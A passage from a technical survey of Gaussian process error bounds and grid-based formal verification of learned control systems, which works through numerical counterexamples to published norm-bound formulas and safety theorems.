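Engineers often know how large f can get. Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022), in *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*, turn this knowledge into a value of B. For a positive kernel on a bounded region, their proposition is

‖f‖ ≤ max |f(x)| / √(min k(x, x')).

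The steep function from the introduction is a counterexample to the proposition, which would otherwise solve most of the problem. On the interval from 0 to 0.1, that function falls from +1 to −1, and the smallest kernel value is 0.995. The proposition gives a norm of at most 1.003, but any function that falls this fast has a norm of at least 20.

No other formula based on the range alone can bound the norm either. For the kernel exp(−|x − x'|) on the interval from −1 to 1, the function sin(mπx) has the squared norm (1 + m²π²)/2 for every whole number m ≥ 1. Its values stay between −1 and 1, so the proposition gives 2.72 for every m, but the actual norm grows with m. It is 4.50 for m = 2, a value Wenzel and colleagues also list, and 44.4 for m = 20.

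The proof correctly starts from the fact that ‖f‖ is the smallest c for which c²k(x, x') − f(x)f(x') is a positive definite kernel. Jackson and colleagues then choose c so that this expression is non-negative for every pair of inputs, but that does not guarantee positive definiteness. For the steep function, their c makes the expression 0.005 when both inputs are 0 or both are 0.1, and 2 when one is 0 and the other is 0.1. These values are all positive, but with coefficients 1 and −1, the double sum that positive definiteness requires to be non-negative is 0.005 − 2 − 2 + 0.005 = −3.99.

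The formula often gives large values. With a squared exponential kernel on an interval four length scales long, it gives 55 times the maximum of |f|, which may well exceed the norm of a slowly varying system. But the value isn't guaranteed to be at least as large as the norm, so a safety certificate that takes B from the formula has a gap. Reed and colleagues also cite the formula as the formal way to obtain B.

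Limits on the derivatives of f do bound the norm for some kernels. For exp(−|x − x'|) on an interval from a to b,

‖f‖² = ½ (f(a)² + f(b)²) + ½ ∫ (f(x)² + f'(x)²) dx.

If |f| ≤ M and |f'| ≤ L, the squared norm is at most M² + (b − a)(M² + L²)/2. For sin(2πx) on the interval from −1 to 1, this gives a norm bound of B = 6.4, above the true norm of 4.5. With more inputs or a smoother kernel, the engineer needs bounds on higher derivatives. The norm for a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν in d dimensions involves derivatives up to order ν + d/2. For the pendulum's three inputs, even ν = 1/2 requires bounds on second derivatives, which engineers seldom have. The norm for the squared exponential kernel involves derivatives of every order.

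### Extrapolating from ever finer grids

The norm of the interpolant rises towards ‖f‖ as exact data become denser, so an engineer can try to estimate ‖f‖ by extrapolation. Hashimoto and colleagues suggested this but gave no systematic procedure, and Reed and colleagues used their method to choose B = 10 for the linear example. In 2023, Abdullah Tokmak and colleagues assumed that the growing norms follow an exponential curve. Wenzel and colleagues replaced that assumption with a convergence rate from approximation theory.

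Their method applies to Matérn kernels and similar ones of finite smoothness. The engineer measures f exactly on a sequence of ever finer grids. Let h be the fill distance of a grid, the largest distance from any input to its nearest grid point. If f is somewhat smoother than membership of the RKHS requires, then

‖f − s‖ ≤ C hᵖ

for some positive C and p. Conversely, such a rate implies extra smoothness. The engineer must assume that f has some extra smoothness but does not need to know how much.

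Algorithm 1 estimates the norm itself. Since ‖s‖² equals ‖f‖² − ‖f − s‖², the algorithm fits the curve c − c'h^q to the values of ‖s‖² and returns √c, the extrapolated norm at h = 0. Algorithm 2 aims at an upper bound and uses nested grids, in which each grid contains the previous one. The changes from one interpolant to the next are then orthogonal, so

‖f‖² = ‖s₀‖² + Σⱼ ‖sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁‖².

The algorithm fits a power of h to the norms of the observed changes, extends that curve to all finer grids and sums the resulting geometric series.

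For sin(2πx) on the interval from −1 to 1, with the kernel exp(−|x − x'|), three grids are enough to show how this works:

| Grid spacing | Readings | Norm of the interpolant |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 9 | 4.041 |
| 1/8 | 17 | 4.381 |
| 1/16 | 33 | 4.469 |

From these values both algorithms return 4.502, and the true norm is 4.499. Adding a ripple, 0.1 sin(64πx), which is zero at every point of all three grids, leaves both estimates at 4.502 but raises the true norm to 14.9. The new function is infinitely differentiable, so it satisfies the smoothness assumption. The theorem establishes that the error eventually shrinks at a certain rate, but not how fine the grid must be for the fitted curve to show that rate. Wenzel and colleagues therefore call their algorithms "to some extent heuristic" and compare them to applying the central limit theorem to a finite sample.

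The tests of both algorithms used Matérn kernels with ν = 1/2, 3/2 and 5/2 on six functions of one variable, with up to 513 readings, and three functions of two variables, with up to 6,561. Wherever the true norm was known and finite, both estimates were within 0.6% of it, though Algorithm 1's was sometimes slightly too low. The paper says that Algorithm 2 always gave an upper bound, but its reported estimate for sin(2πx) with ν = 1/2 is 4.49873, below the true norm of 4.49880. The difference is negligible in practice, but it confirms that Algorithm 2 gives an estimate, not a guaranteed upper bound.

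The norm also depends strongly on the kernel. For sin(2πx) it rises from 4.5 to 21 and then to 65 as the kernel becomes smoother. The function |x| has a norm of 1.53 for ν = 1/2 but no finite norm for the other two kernels. Wenzel and colleagues argue that an engineer can easily notice this problem because the interpolant's norm grows without limit.

In their control example, Wenzel and colleagues learn a faster approximation of an existing control law for a stirred chemical reactor. The existing law solves an optimisation problem at every state, and the engineer can evaluate it on a computer without noise or danger. Algorithm 1 estimated its norm at 46.0. They then interpolated the law from 50 random states and found no violation of the resulting error bound on a grid of 10,000 points. This is a weak test, because only a worst-case function reaches the bound, so a value of B well below the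 true norm might also have passed.

Learning the dynamics of a real machine is harder. The pendulum has three inputs, so a grid with 81 points per axis, as in the two-variable tests, would require 531,441 exact readings, some at forbidden angles. Sensor noise would also inflate the interpolant's norm on a fine grid, as in the example with two readings. Wenzel and colleagues leave noisy and restricted measurements to future work. They also exclude the squared exponential kernel, partly because its RKHS is small and partly because the matching convergence theory does not yet exist.

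### Random functions that fit the data

An engineer with only a few noisy readings from safe inputs can also generate random functions that fit them and compute their norms. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) builds each function as a weighted sum of bumps. It chooses some of the weights so that the function agrees with the readings up to noise, and draws the other weights and the remaining centres at random. A closed formula for such sums gives each function's norm. *PACSBO* then requires B to be at least the average of these norms plus a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. For a target function with norm 1, using 5,000 random functions, the required B was 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

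Hoeffding's inequality bounds only the difference between the average norm of 5,000 random functions and the average over infinitely many. The method separately assumes that ‖f‖ does not exceed the average over infinitely many, which depends on how many bumps the engineer allows and how large their weights may be. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail if the true norm is very large, the readings are few and the limit on the weights is too small. Generating more random functions cannot correct this.

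Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, use the upper end of the distribution instead of its average. They sort 1,000 random functions by norm, discard some of the largest and take B from the largest that remains. They assume that ‖f‖ and the random norms are independent draws from the same distribution. A binomial formula then gives the number they may discard. They can discard nearly 80 of the 1,000 and still have B large enough with probability 90%, at a confidence of 99%. If the error bound itself has delta = 0.01, the final bound is guaranteed to hold with probability 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%.

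In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, B was too small for only two, although the guarantee allows about 20. But the test functions were random sums of bumps, much like those used to compute B, so the test came close to satisfying the assumption. Fiedler and colleagues had found that functions of this kind bend less sharply than others with the same norm, and there is no reason to expect a real machine's function to resemble them. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed f is not drawn from the distribution of computer-generated functions and that their assumption essentially puts them in a Bayesian setting.

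They also estimate separate norms on small cubes around the data, because f may be much rougher in unsafe regions that the system should never enter. With the kernel exp(−|x − x'|), for example, sin(2πx) has norm 4.50 on the interval from −1 to 1 but only 1.74 between 0 and 1/4. With a squared exponential kernel, a function has the same norm on both intervals, because its values on the smaller one determine the whole function.

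### Uncertain length scales and approximate kernels

Even a correct B is specific to one kernel, and engineers usually fit the kernel's length scale to the data. To allow for uncertainty in the length scale of a squared exponential kernel, an engineer can use a range. If f has norm at most B for some length scale between ℓ_min and ℓ_max, the engineer can use ℓ_min and multiply B by (ℓ_max/ℓ_min)^(d/2). For the pendulum's three inputs and a twofold range, this multiplies B by 2.8, but the engineer still has to justify the range.

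Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, combine a prior distribution over the length scales with the readings to compute a region that contains the correct length scales with high probability. Their error bound allows for every length scale in that region. They treat f as a draw from a Gaussian process, so the correct length scales are those of that process. A fixed function has no single correct length scale, since it may belong to the spaces of many different ones.

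In 2019, Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues proposed repeatedly shortening the length scale and raising B during Bayesian optimisation, so that the space eventually contains f. Tokmak and colleagues point out that the method does not show when this has happened and gives no safety guarantee.

Jackson et al., Reed et al. and Tokmak et al. all defend the standard assumption by noting that functions in the RKHS of common kernels can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. This does not justify a particular B, because the norm may grow as the approximation improves. For example, under a squared exponential kernel with s = ℓ = 1, a Gaussian bump of width 10 stays within 0.005 of the constant function 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 and has norm 2.7, while a bump of width 100 stays within 0.00005 but has norm 8.4.

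Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, account for the remaining difference. Suppose some function g with norm at most B stays within η of f at every input. The regression then sees f − g as extra noise of size up to η, which may have the same sign in every reading and so need not average out. It shifts the prediction by at most η Σᵢ |aᵢ(x)|, where aᵢ(x) are the weights of the readings, and this is at most η √(n/lambda) sigma(x). The engineer can therefore take an error bound for g and add

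η + η √(n/lambda) sigma(x).

With n = 100, lambda = 0.01 and η = 0.005, this raises the scaling factor beta by 0.5 and adds 0.005 to the bound. The theorem now holds for constants, straight lines and functions with a kink, but the engineer has to know η as well as B.

### Neural networks inside the kernel

A deep kernel passes the inputs through a neural network ψ before comparing them:

k(x, x') = k₀(ψ(x), ψ(x')),

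where k₀ is usually the squared exponential kernel. *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis* (2023) explains the motivation: standard kernels have only a few adjustable parameters and often leave large uncertainty about complex dynamics. Reed and colleagues train the network as a model of f. It then tends to place inputs with similar outputs close together, so that a reading at one input also reduces sigma(x) at distant inputs where f behaves alike.

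For the five-dimensional car model with √lambda set to a tenth of the noise limit, the deep kernel reduced the average probabilistic bound of Reed and colleagues from 6.16 to 0.40. The actual error fell by a smaller factor, from 0.68 to 0.06.

The smaller bound depends on keeping the ordinary kernel's B, which Reed and colleagues do not prove is allowed. They argue that the network should raise the smallest kernel value in the region, and that the formula of Jackson and colleagues would then give a norm no larger than before. They say only that this rise is reasonable to expect, and the formula is false whether or not it occurs.

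Moving inputs closer together can greatly increase the norm of f. The functions in the deep kernel's RKHS have the form g(ψ(x)), with g in the RKHS of k₀, and the norm of f is the smallest norm of any g for which f(x) = g(ψ(x)). If the network maps two inputs to the same point, every function in the space takes the same value at both, so no B is large enough for an f that takes different values there. If the network instead places them a tenth of a length scale apart, and f is +1 at one and −1 at the other, the norm of f is at least 20, for the same reason as with the steep function. After an exact reading of f at one of these inputs, sigma at the other is only 0.1. With B = 10, the error bound there is then at most 1, but the interpolant's actual error is about 2.

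Even a perfect network does not justify the old B. If ψ(x) equals f(x), then g must be g(z) = z, which the squared exponential space does not contain. Adding a linear kernel to k₀ would solve this problem, but for an imperfect network the engineer still needs a bound on the norm of g. *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis* warns that a poorly trained network may lead to underestimated uncertainty.

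Reusing data creates a further problem for probabilistic bounds. Reed and colleagues suggest training the network on many readings and then using a small subset of them for the regression. The kernel, and therefore the weights a(x), then depend on the noise in that subset, but Hoeffding's inequality requires weights independent of the noise. Using separate data for the regression would avoid this. Their deterministic theorem is unaffected as long as B is correct for the trained kernel.

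### Bounds without B

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, avoid B by treating f as a random draw from a Gaussian process with a known kernel, measured with normal noise. As in the uniform bound from a grid, they divide delta among the centres of M balls of radius τ that cover the region, and rely on continuity elsewhere: with probability at least 1 − delta, for every x,

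|f(x) − mu(x)| ≤ beta (sigma(x) + ω(τ)) + (L_f + L_mu) τ, with beta = √(2 ln(M/delta)).

Here L_f and L_mu are Lipschitz constants of f and mu, and ω(τ) limits how much sigma can change over a distance τ. The engineer can compute everything except L_f from the data and the kernel. Beta again grows slowly as τ shrinks. On an interval of length 10 with delta = 0.01, beta is about 5.3 for τ = 0.001 and 7.1 for τ = 10⁻⁸.

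Lederer and colleagues note that simple physical models often supply the Lipschitz constant L_f. When they don't, L_f can be derived from the assumption that f is a draw from a Gaussian process. If the process is sufficiently smooth, the partial derivatives of f are also draws from Gaussian processes, and bounding their maxima gives a Lipschitz constant that holds with a chosen probability. In their numerical test this constant was 10 to 100 times too large, but this had little effect on the error bound, which multiplies the constant by τ = 10⁻⁸.

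They apply the bound to a controller that cancels the learned part of the dynamics and corrects the remaining error by feedback. With probability at least 1 − delta, the tracking error shrinks until it is at most the model's error bound divided by a factor that grows with the feedback gains. In a simulation with 81 readings from part of the state space, this limit on the tracking error was small near the data and much larger elsewhere. They describe the resulting safety bound as rather conservative. In a second simulation, of a two-joint robot arm, they took L_f as known.

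The drawback is that the probability now also averages over possible functions. Lederer and colleagues point out that their assumption covers far more functions than the RKHS does. For the squared exponential kernel, it covers all continuous functions instead of only analytic ones. But the bound can still fail for a function that the assumption covers. The steep function is continuous, and its error at input 0.1 is 20 sigma, while the bound with beta = 7.1 allows little more than 7 sigma. The theorem also assumes that the kernel is known, although Lederer and colleagues optimised its parameters in their first simulation.

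A known Lipschitz constant L can also give a deterministic bound without a kernel. If the noise never exceeds w, f(x) must lie within w + L‖x − xᵢ‖ of every reading yᵢ. Fiedler and colleagues use a bound of this kind in LoSBO, an algorithm for safe tuning. Because a Lipschitz constant is a weaker assumption than a norm bound, it gives wider intervals. In the earlier example with one exact reading, f(0) = 0.8, the norm bound B = 1 implies L = 1. The Lipschitz constant alone puts f(1) between −0.2 and 1.8, a range of 2.0, while the norm bound gives a range of 0.95. At x = 3 the ranges are 6.0 and 1.2.

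Engineers can sometimes derive L from physical quantities. For example, the pendulum's moment of inertia determines how strongly a change in torque affects its acceleration. Readings alone again give only a lower bound, which is the steepest slope between any two readings, and Tokmak and colleagues consider estimating L about as difficult as estimating the norm. An engineer can also combine kernel regression with Lipschitz limits or other geometric properties. Wenzel and colleagues caution that such combinations have to be worked out case by case and that much of the existing kernel theory no longer applies to them.

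## Verification by dividing the state space into cells

An error bound limits how wrong the learned model can be in one time step, but a safety question usually concerns many steps and many possible starting states. One way to answer it is to divide the state space into finitely many cells, determine which cells the system can reach from each cell in one step, and let a computer search the resulting finite model. Engineers call such a model an abstraction. Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, built the first one they knew of for a system with unknown dynamics. They used it to check whether the system stays in a safe region. Jackson and colleagues later extended the method to more complicated tasks, in the same paper that proposes the incorrect formula for B. (John Jackson signed its 2025 journal version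 as John Skovbekk.)

The system follows x(t+1) = f(x(t), a(t)), where the controller picks the action a(t) from a finite list. The dynamics are deterministic, but the sensor that records the next state is noisy. The engineer states the task in temporal logic, a formal language for describing events over time. A typical task is to reach a goal region G without first entering an obstacle O or leaving the domain, with probability at least 0.95.

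The engineer fits one regression for each action and each component of the state, then lays a grid over the domain. The grid lines follow the borders of G and O, so that no cell lies partly inside either region. One extra state stands for everything outside the domain. For each cell and action, a search procedure finds a box, called the image of the cell, that contains the prediction mu(x) for every x in the cell. The procedure also finds an upper limit on sigma(x) over the cell, and multiplying that limit by beta gives an error bound for the whole cell. Jackson and colleagues take beta from Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem.

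### One cell with numbers

Suppose the cells are squares with sides of 0.25, and the image of one cell under the learned model extends from 0.32 to 0.42 horizontally and from 0.08 to 0.18 vertically. For each component, the model's error is at most 0.03 everywhere in the cell with probability 0.99. The engineer widens the image by 0.03 on every side, so that it extends from 0.29 to 0.45 horizontally and from 0.05 to 0.21 vertically, and compares it with the other cells.

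Cell A covers 0.25–0.50 by 0–0.25 and contains the whole widened image. If both error bounds hold, the next state is in A. If the bounds hold independently of each other, both hold with probability at least 0.99² = 0.9801, so the probability interval for a transition to A is [0.9801, 1].

Cell B lies to the right of A, at 0.50–0.75 by 0–0.25, and the widened image does not overlap it. The system can enter B only if an error bound fails, so the interval for the probability of entering B is [0, 0.0199].

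If the image moves right to 0.42–0.52, it straddles the border between A and B, and both intervals become [0, 1]. A better error bound would not help, because even a perfect model sends some states of the cell to A and others to B. The engineer has to use smaller cells. If the image covers 0.38–0.48 instead, only the widened image crosses the border, so more data could also solve the problem.

The error margin need not be 0.03 for every target. Jackson and colleagues prove that the intervals are narrowest when the margin equals the gap between the image and the border of the target cell. For A the gap is 0.07, so the engineer can use a margin of almost 0.07 and get a smaller delta. With a low-noise sensor, a slightly larger margin makes delta much smaller. For B = 10, R = 0.01 and 2,000 readings, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% widens the error bound by only about 0.02%, because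 nearly all of beta comes from B. With delta this small, most intervals are practically 0, practically 1, or [0, 1].

### From intervals to verdicts

The cells, actions and intervals form an interval Markov decision process, a finite model whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals. A model checker, a program that tests such a model against a task, works backwards from the goal. Let p_k(q) be a lower bound on the probability of completing the task within k steps from cell q. It is 1 in G and 0 in O and outside the domain. Everywhere else p₀(q) = 0, and

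p_k(q) = min over a, min over θ of Σ θ(q') p_{k−1}(q').

Here θ ranges over all probability distributions that lie within the intervals for cell q and action a. To find the worst distribution, the program gives every target cell its lower limit and then assigns the remaining probability to the cells with the lowest values, as far as their upper limits allow. Replacing both minima with maxima gives an upper bound.

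If A belongs to G and B to O in the example, the worst-case distribution assigns probability 0.9801 to A and 0.0199 to B. The lower bound of 0.9801 exceeds the required 0.95, so the verdict is yes for every starting state in the cell. With delta = 0.05 for each component, the lower bound would be 0.9025 and the upper bound would still be 1, so the cell would be undecided. The verdict is no if the upper bound is below 0.95.

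Because the program also computes the worst case over actions, a positive result holds for every possible controller. It therefore holds even when sensor noise during operation changes which action the controller chooses. Jackson and colleagues point out that this abstraction cannot be used to design a controller, because with a noisy sensor the controller would not know for certain which cell the system is in.

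The finite model introduces two kinds of false alarm. If a cell's widened image overlaps the cell itself, the interval for the probability of staying there may be [0, 1]. Under the worst distribution, the system then stays there forever and the lower bound on the probability of reaching G is zero, even if every real trajectory leaves after three steps. The model also treats the upper limits for different targets separately. When an image straddles A and B, neither has a positive minimum probability, so the worst distribution may assign 0.0199 to each of fifty obstacle cells, or 0.995 in total, although the probability of any error bound failing is only 0.0199. Choosing the margin separately for each target reduces the second problem, since distant cells get a much smaller upper limit.

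### Confidence inside the transition probabilities

Jackson and colleagues prove in their correctness theorem that, for every starting state in a cell and every control strategy, the probability of completing the task, given the data, lies between the computed lower and upper bounds. The proof is by induction over time steps, and each step requires the true transition probability to lie in its interval.

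That requirement can fail. The system is deterministic, so the next state from a given state and action is always f(x, a), and the true transition probability is either 0 or 1. The figure of 0.9801 reflects noise in data that the engineer collected earlier. The example cell always leads to A if the error bound is right, but if the bound is wrong, some state in that cell may always lead to B. The true probability of A from that state would then be 0, which is outside [0.9801, 1]. For a given data set, the theorem therefore holds only if the error bounds hold.

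The finite model includes a separate chance of error in the learned model at every step, even though f and the data stay the same throughout a run, so its result is often too pessimistic. Suppose a system must stay in its domain for 100 steps, and each step has a failure probability of 0.0199. The finite model gives a lower bound of 0.9801¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, on the probability that the system stays inside. But the underlying error bound is uniform, so it holds at all states at once with 98% confidence. When it holds, the system stays inside for any number of steps.

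Over an unlimited horizon, any positive failure probability per step reduces the finite model's lower bound on the probability of staying inside to zero. Yet the published maps show cells that meet the 95% requirement forever. This can happen if delta is so small that rounding, or the rule for stopping the iteration, removes its effect.

The result can also be too optimistic. Suppose three cells lie in a row and the third is forbidden. The model predicts that the system stays in cell 1, and that it returns to cell 1 if it is ever in cell 2. Suppose also that the error margins ruling out moves from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 each hold with probability 0.8. The finite model multiplies the two failure probabilities, which gives a 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 probability of reaching the forbidden cell in two steps, so the system passes a 95% safety requirement. But a single unlucky data set can cause both errors.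 The system could then reach the forbidden cell for up to 20% of data sets, and with any of those data sets it would do so on every run. Low sensor noise makes such intermediate probabilities rare in practice, but the theorem does not exclude them.

The alternative is to state the confidence once, outside the model. The engineer fixes delta in advance and builds the abstraction as if the error bound were certain. Each transition is then certain, impossible or unknown, and a yes means that, with the chosen confidence (98% in the example), every trajectory from the cell completes the task. If random disturbances also act on the system, the intervals describe only the disturbances, and the final guarantee consists of a safety probability and a separate confidence. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives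 guarantees of this kind, using intervals built from noisy observations and a known Lipschitz constant. The controllers meet their specification with a confidence chosen beforehand.

Jackson and colleagues correctly object that such a confidence is not a probability of anything the system does. Their single number is easier to compare with a requirement of 0.95, but it isn't a probability of the system's behaviour either, because f is fixed under the RKHS assumption.

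Multiplying 0.99 by 0.99 requires the further assumption that the noise in different components of the state is independent. The 2020 paper states this assumption. The proof in the journal version uses it, but the problem statement does not list it. If the inputs were fixed in advance, independent noise would make the errors of the separate regressions independent, but a disturbance that affects several components together would not. Adding the failure probabilities instead avoids the assumption and here lowers the guaranteed probability only from 0.9801 to 0.98.

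### Case studies

All the case studies use simulated data. For the 2020 paper, Jackson and colleagues took 100 readings from the square between −4 and 4 in each coordinate. They divided the square into 256 cells for linear systems and 1,024 for a nonlinear one. With an error margin of 0.11, they found large regions from which three linear systems stay inside the square for ten steps. Smaller margins shrank the guaranteed region of one system to almost nothing, because the error bound no longer held with useful probability. For a system that could switch between two of the linear laws at every step, the guaranteed region was the part safe under both. The nonlinear system slowly spirals outwards, and after ten steps only states around the origin still had a guarantee.

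In the journal version, Jackson and colleagues compared abstractions built from different amounts of data with one built from the true equations. The system was linear and two-dimensional, and it had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles.

| Readings | Average width of the intervals, relative to the known system | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 times | 2.9 s |
| 500 | 24 times | 10.3 s |
| 2,000 | 16 times | 140 s |

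With twenty times as much data, the intervals were a third as wide, but the computation took nearly 50 times as long. Some cells stay undecided even when the equations are known, because their images straddle borders.

Another test varied the cell size on a different linear system with 200 readings, using between 17 and 10,001 states in the finite model. Finer cells narrowed the average gap between the upper and lower bounds, but each further refinement helped less. Choosing the error margin separately for each pair of cells gave the smallest gap at every resolution. In an earlier version of the paper, a run with 1,601 states took 482 seconds to find the images and error bounds, 20 seconds to compute the intervals and 0.2 seconds to do the model checking. More data gives the formula for mu(x) more terms to bound, which can loosen the box around an image unless the search runs longer.

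For a switched system with two actions and 400 readings per action, verification found a region from which the system stays inside the domain whichever actions the controller takes. A nonlinear system needed 2,000 readings and 16,384 cells. The journal version reports a computation time of 38 minutes for the nonlinear system, while the earlier version reports 91.2 hours. The undecided region grew as the horizon lengthened, partly because some cells might lead back to themselves.

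Jackson and colleagues show the undecided states on maps for these two-dimensional systems and give percentages for their largest example, a three-dimensional model of an aircraft with an existing controller. The aircraft had to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, and if it entered a restricted zone, it had to visit another area before the goal. They used 100,000 readings and started with 280 cells. By volume, 21.4% of the cells received a yes, 17.5% received a no, and 61.1% were undecided. Twelve rounds of splitting undecided cells took 35 hours and produced 309,092 cells. The undecided share fell to 24.3%, with 49.3% yes and 26.4% no. The result also exposed a weakness in the controller, which had no guarantee of reaching the required area from most of the restricted zone.

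To handle so much data, they fitted a separate model for each cell from its nearest 1,000 readings and computed a separate value of B for each cell. Their formula gives a small cell a B close to the largest value of |f| in it, but for the squared exponential kernel, the norm of f does not shrink with the region. The models also aren't covered by a single uniform bound. A single confidence statement for all 309,092 cells would require dividing delta among them, which adds about 12.6 to the logarithm in beta.

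They also compared their method with barrier certificates, functions that bound the probability of leaving a safe set without using a grid. On the first linear system with 500 readings, the cell method took 0.82 seconds and the barrier method took 12 seconds, and after five steps the barrier method gave no guarantee. The comparison covers only one linear system and polynomial barriers of degree eight. The two results are also different kinds of guarantee, because the barrier method's 95% confidence is stated separately.

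The published settings cannot produce the published results, so the computations must have used other constants. For the nonlinear system, the paper prescribes lambda = 1 + 2/n and a squared exponential kernel with s = ℓ = 1. With 2,000 readings, sigma(x) is then at least 0.022, however the readings are arranged. The smallest kernel value on the 4-by-4 domain is exp(−16), so the paper's formula makes B about 2,981 times the largest value of |f|, which is 8.3. This gives B ≈ 24,800 and an error bound above 500 on a domain only 4 wide. Even with B = 8.3, the smallest value that could be valid, the error bound would be at least 0.19, or six cell widths. The maps show how the method behaves as data and cells change, but they do not prove anything about these systems.

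The error bound used by Jackson and colleagues can never fall below about 1.2R, although they also expect the learning error to vanish with unlimited data. Their formula for the information gain grows in proportion to n, which cancels the reduction in sigma(x). The determinant formula used by Fiedler and colleagues does not have this problem.

### Designing a controller

If the controller can measure the state exactly, engineers can also use the same kind of finite model to choose the actions. *Strategy Synthesis for Partially-known Switched Stochastic Systems* (Jackson, Frew and colleagues, 2021) splits the dynamics into a part the engineer knows, such as a linear approximation, and a remainder to be learned. Random noise also acts on the system at every step, so after widening each image by the error bound, the method widens it again by a margin that the noise rarely exceeds, for example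 1% of the time.

The program now looks for the action with the best worst case, so the minimum over a becomes a maximum. For tasks with several stages, it adds a small memory to the finite model to record which stages are complete. The calculation also bounds how much better any other controller could do. If the chosen strategy succeeds with probability at least 0.90, and the upper bound is 0.97 when both the actions and the transition probabilities are as favourable as possible, then no other controller's success probability can be more than 0.07 higher.

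The transition theorem in this paper contains an error. When the learned model is outside its margin, the theorem uses the probability that all components fail together, although the failure of any one is enough. With two components and delta = 0.05 for each, the formula gives 0.0025 instead of 0.0975. The same error affects the noise margins. The resulting upper limits are too small, so the model can understate the risk of hitting an obstacle. The formulas in the 2020 paper and the journal version of the verification paper do not contain this error.

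*Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis* uses deep kernels, which pass the inputs through a neural network first. For each cell, the method finds linear functions that bound the network's output from above and below, and from these the range of mu(x) and sigma(x). The results for three simulated systems, each after two rounds of splitting the most uncertain cells, are:

| System | Kernel | Final number of cells | Total time | Yes | Undecided |
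|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | deep | 861 before splitting | 13 minutes | 73.5% | 0.07% |
| 3 dimensions, car | squared exponential | 40,482 | 82 hours | 36.7% | 19.9% |
| 3 dimensions, car | deep | 38,885 | 7.5 hours | 42.7% | 13.3% |
| 5 dimensions, car | deep | 42,633 | 5.7 hours | 44.4% | 39.5% |

Training used 1,000 to 50,000 readings per action for the networks and 100 to 400 for the regressions. In the three-dimensional example, almost all of the time saved came from bounding the kernel faster, which took about 9 minutes instead of 81 hours for the initial grid.

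These guarantees assume that f is a draw from a Gaussian process with the learned kernel, not that its RKHS norm is bounded. The method adds sigma²(x) to the variance of the noise that acts on the system at each step. As in the RKHS version, this treats a fixed model error as if it were redrawn at every step. Suppose the error shifts a vehicle's position at each step, has a standard deviation of 0.1 and hardly varies over the distance travelled. The shifts then add up in the same direction, and the total after ten steps exceeds 0.8 with a probability of 42%. If the error were redrawn at each step, the probability would be about 1%. The slack from the cells may offset some of this difference, but the proof does not show this.

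The learned kernel can also be overconfident. For one of the four actions of the two-dimensional system, the true value was within two standard deviations for only 21% of the predictions, compared with about 95% for a correct model. Adding a network layer or changing the training settings fixed this, but the problem was visible only because the true dynamics were known. In the reported simulations, all 1,000 runs succeeded from each tested region with a high lower bound, and also from a region whose computed interval was 0.38 to 1. These results support the bounds for a few starting regions of these simulated systems, under the kernels finally chosen.

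### Cells that come from the kernel

Finding the image of every cell is the slowest step with an ordinary kernel. *Data-Driven Abstractions via Binary-Tree Gaussian Processes for Formal Verification* (Schön, Naseer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this step by using a discontinuous kernel built on a binary tree. With this kernel, mu(x) and sigma(x) are constant on each of a finite number of pieces, which serve as the cells. Instead of searching each cell for the worst prediction, the program computes only two integrals for each pair of cells, one for the lower limit and one for the upper. The regression takes time proportional to n instead of n³.

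However, this kernel's RKHS contains only piecewise constant functions, so a smoothly varying f does not belong to it. Schön and colleagues add a term to the error bound for the difference between f and a piecewise constant approximation. Smaller cells reduce that difference, so the grid still has to be fine where f changes quickly.

They also criticise interval Markov decision processes for treating the uncertainty in each cell separately. The worst case may combine a prediction that is too high in one cell with a prediction that is too low in the next, even if no smooth f could produce both errors. They describe the results as inconsistent and overly conservative. Their own method still uses an interval model, though without actions.

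### The cost of the grid

The number of cells in a uniform grid grows exponentially with the state dimension. The nonlinear example in the journal version has 128 cells along each axis and takes about 0.14 seconds per cell. Both figures stay fixed in the table.

| State dimensions | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16,384 | 38 minutes |
| 3 | 2.1 million | 3.4 days |
| 4 | 268 million | 1.2 years |
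| 5 | 34 billion | 150 years |

These times are underestimates, because a higher-dimensional system also needs more regressions and more data. The number of pairs of cells grows even faster, from 268 million in two dimensions to 4.4 trillion in three. Jackson and colleagues note that their algorithm takes polynomial time in the number of cells, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension.

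Splitting only the cells that matter gave the final models in the deep-kernel examples about a tenth as many cells as a uniform grid at the finest resolution. But the five-dimensional car model still had 42,633 cells, equivalent to only about eight divisions per axis, and almost 40% of the volume remained undecided. A quadrotor drone, whose usual model has twelve state variables, would need 4,096 cells to cut every axis in half and about 69 billion to divide each axis into eight.

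*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by first compressing the state into fewer coordinates with an autoencoder, a type of neural network. Its error bound is the noise-free version of Reed and colleagues' deterministic bound, sigma(x) √(B² − c). Because the bound is deterministic, the transition probabilities include no confidence level, but the bound requires exact readings and a valid B for the function learned in the new coordinates. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) examines how good the finite models themselves can be, and *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) offers asymptotic convergence guarantees for controllers designed from data.

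## Verification with barrier certificates

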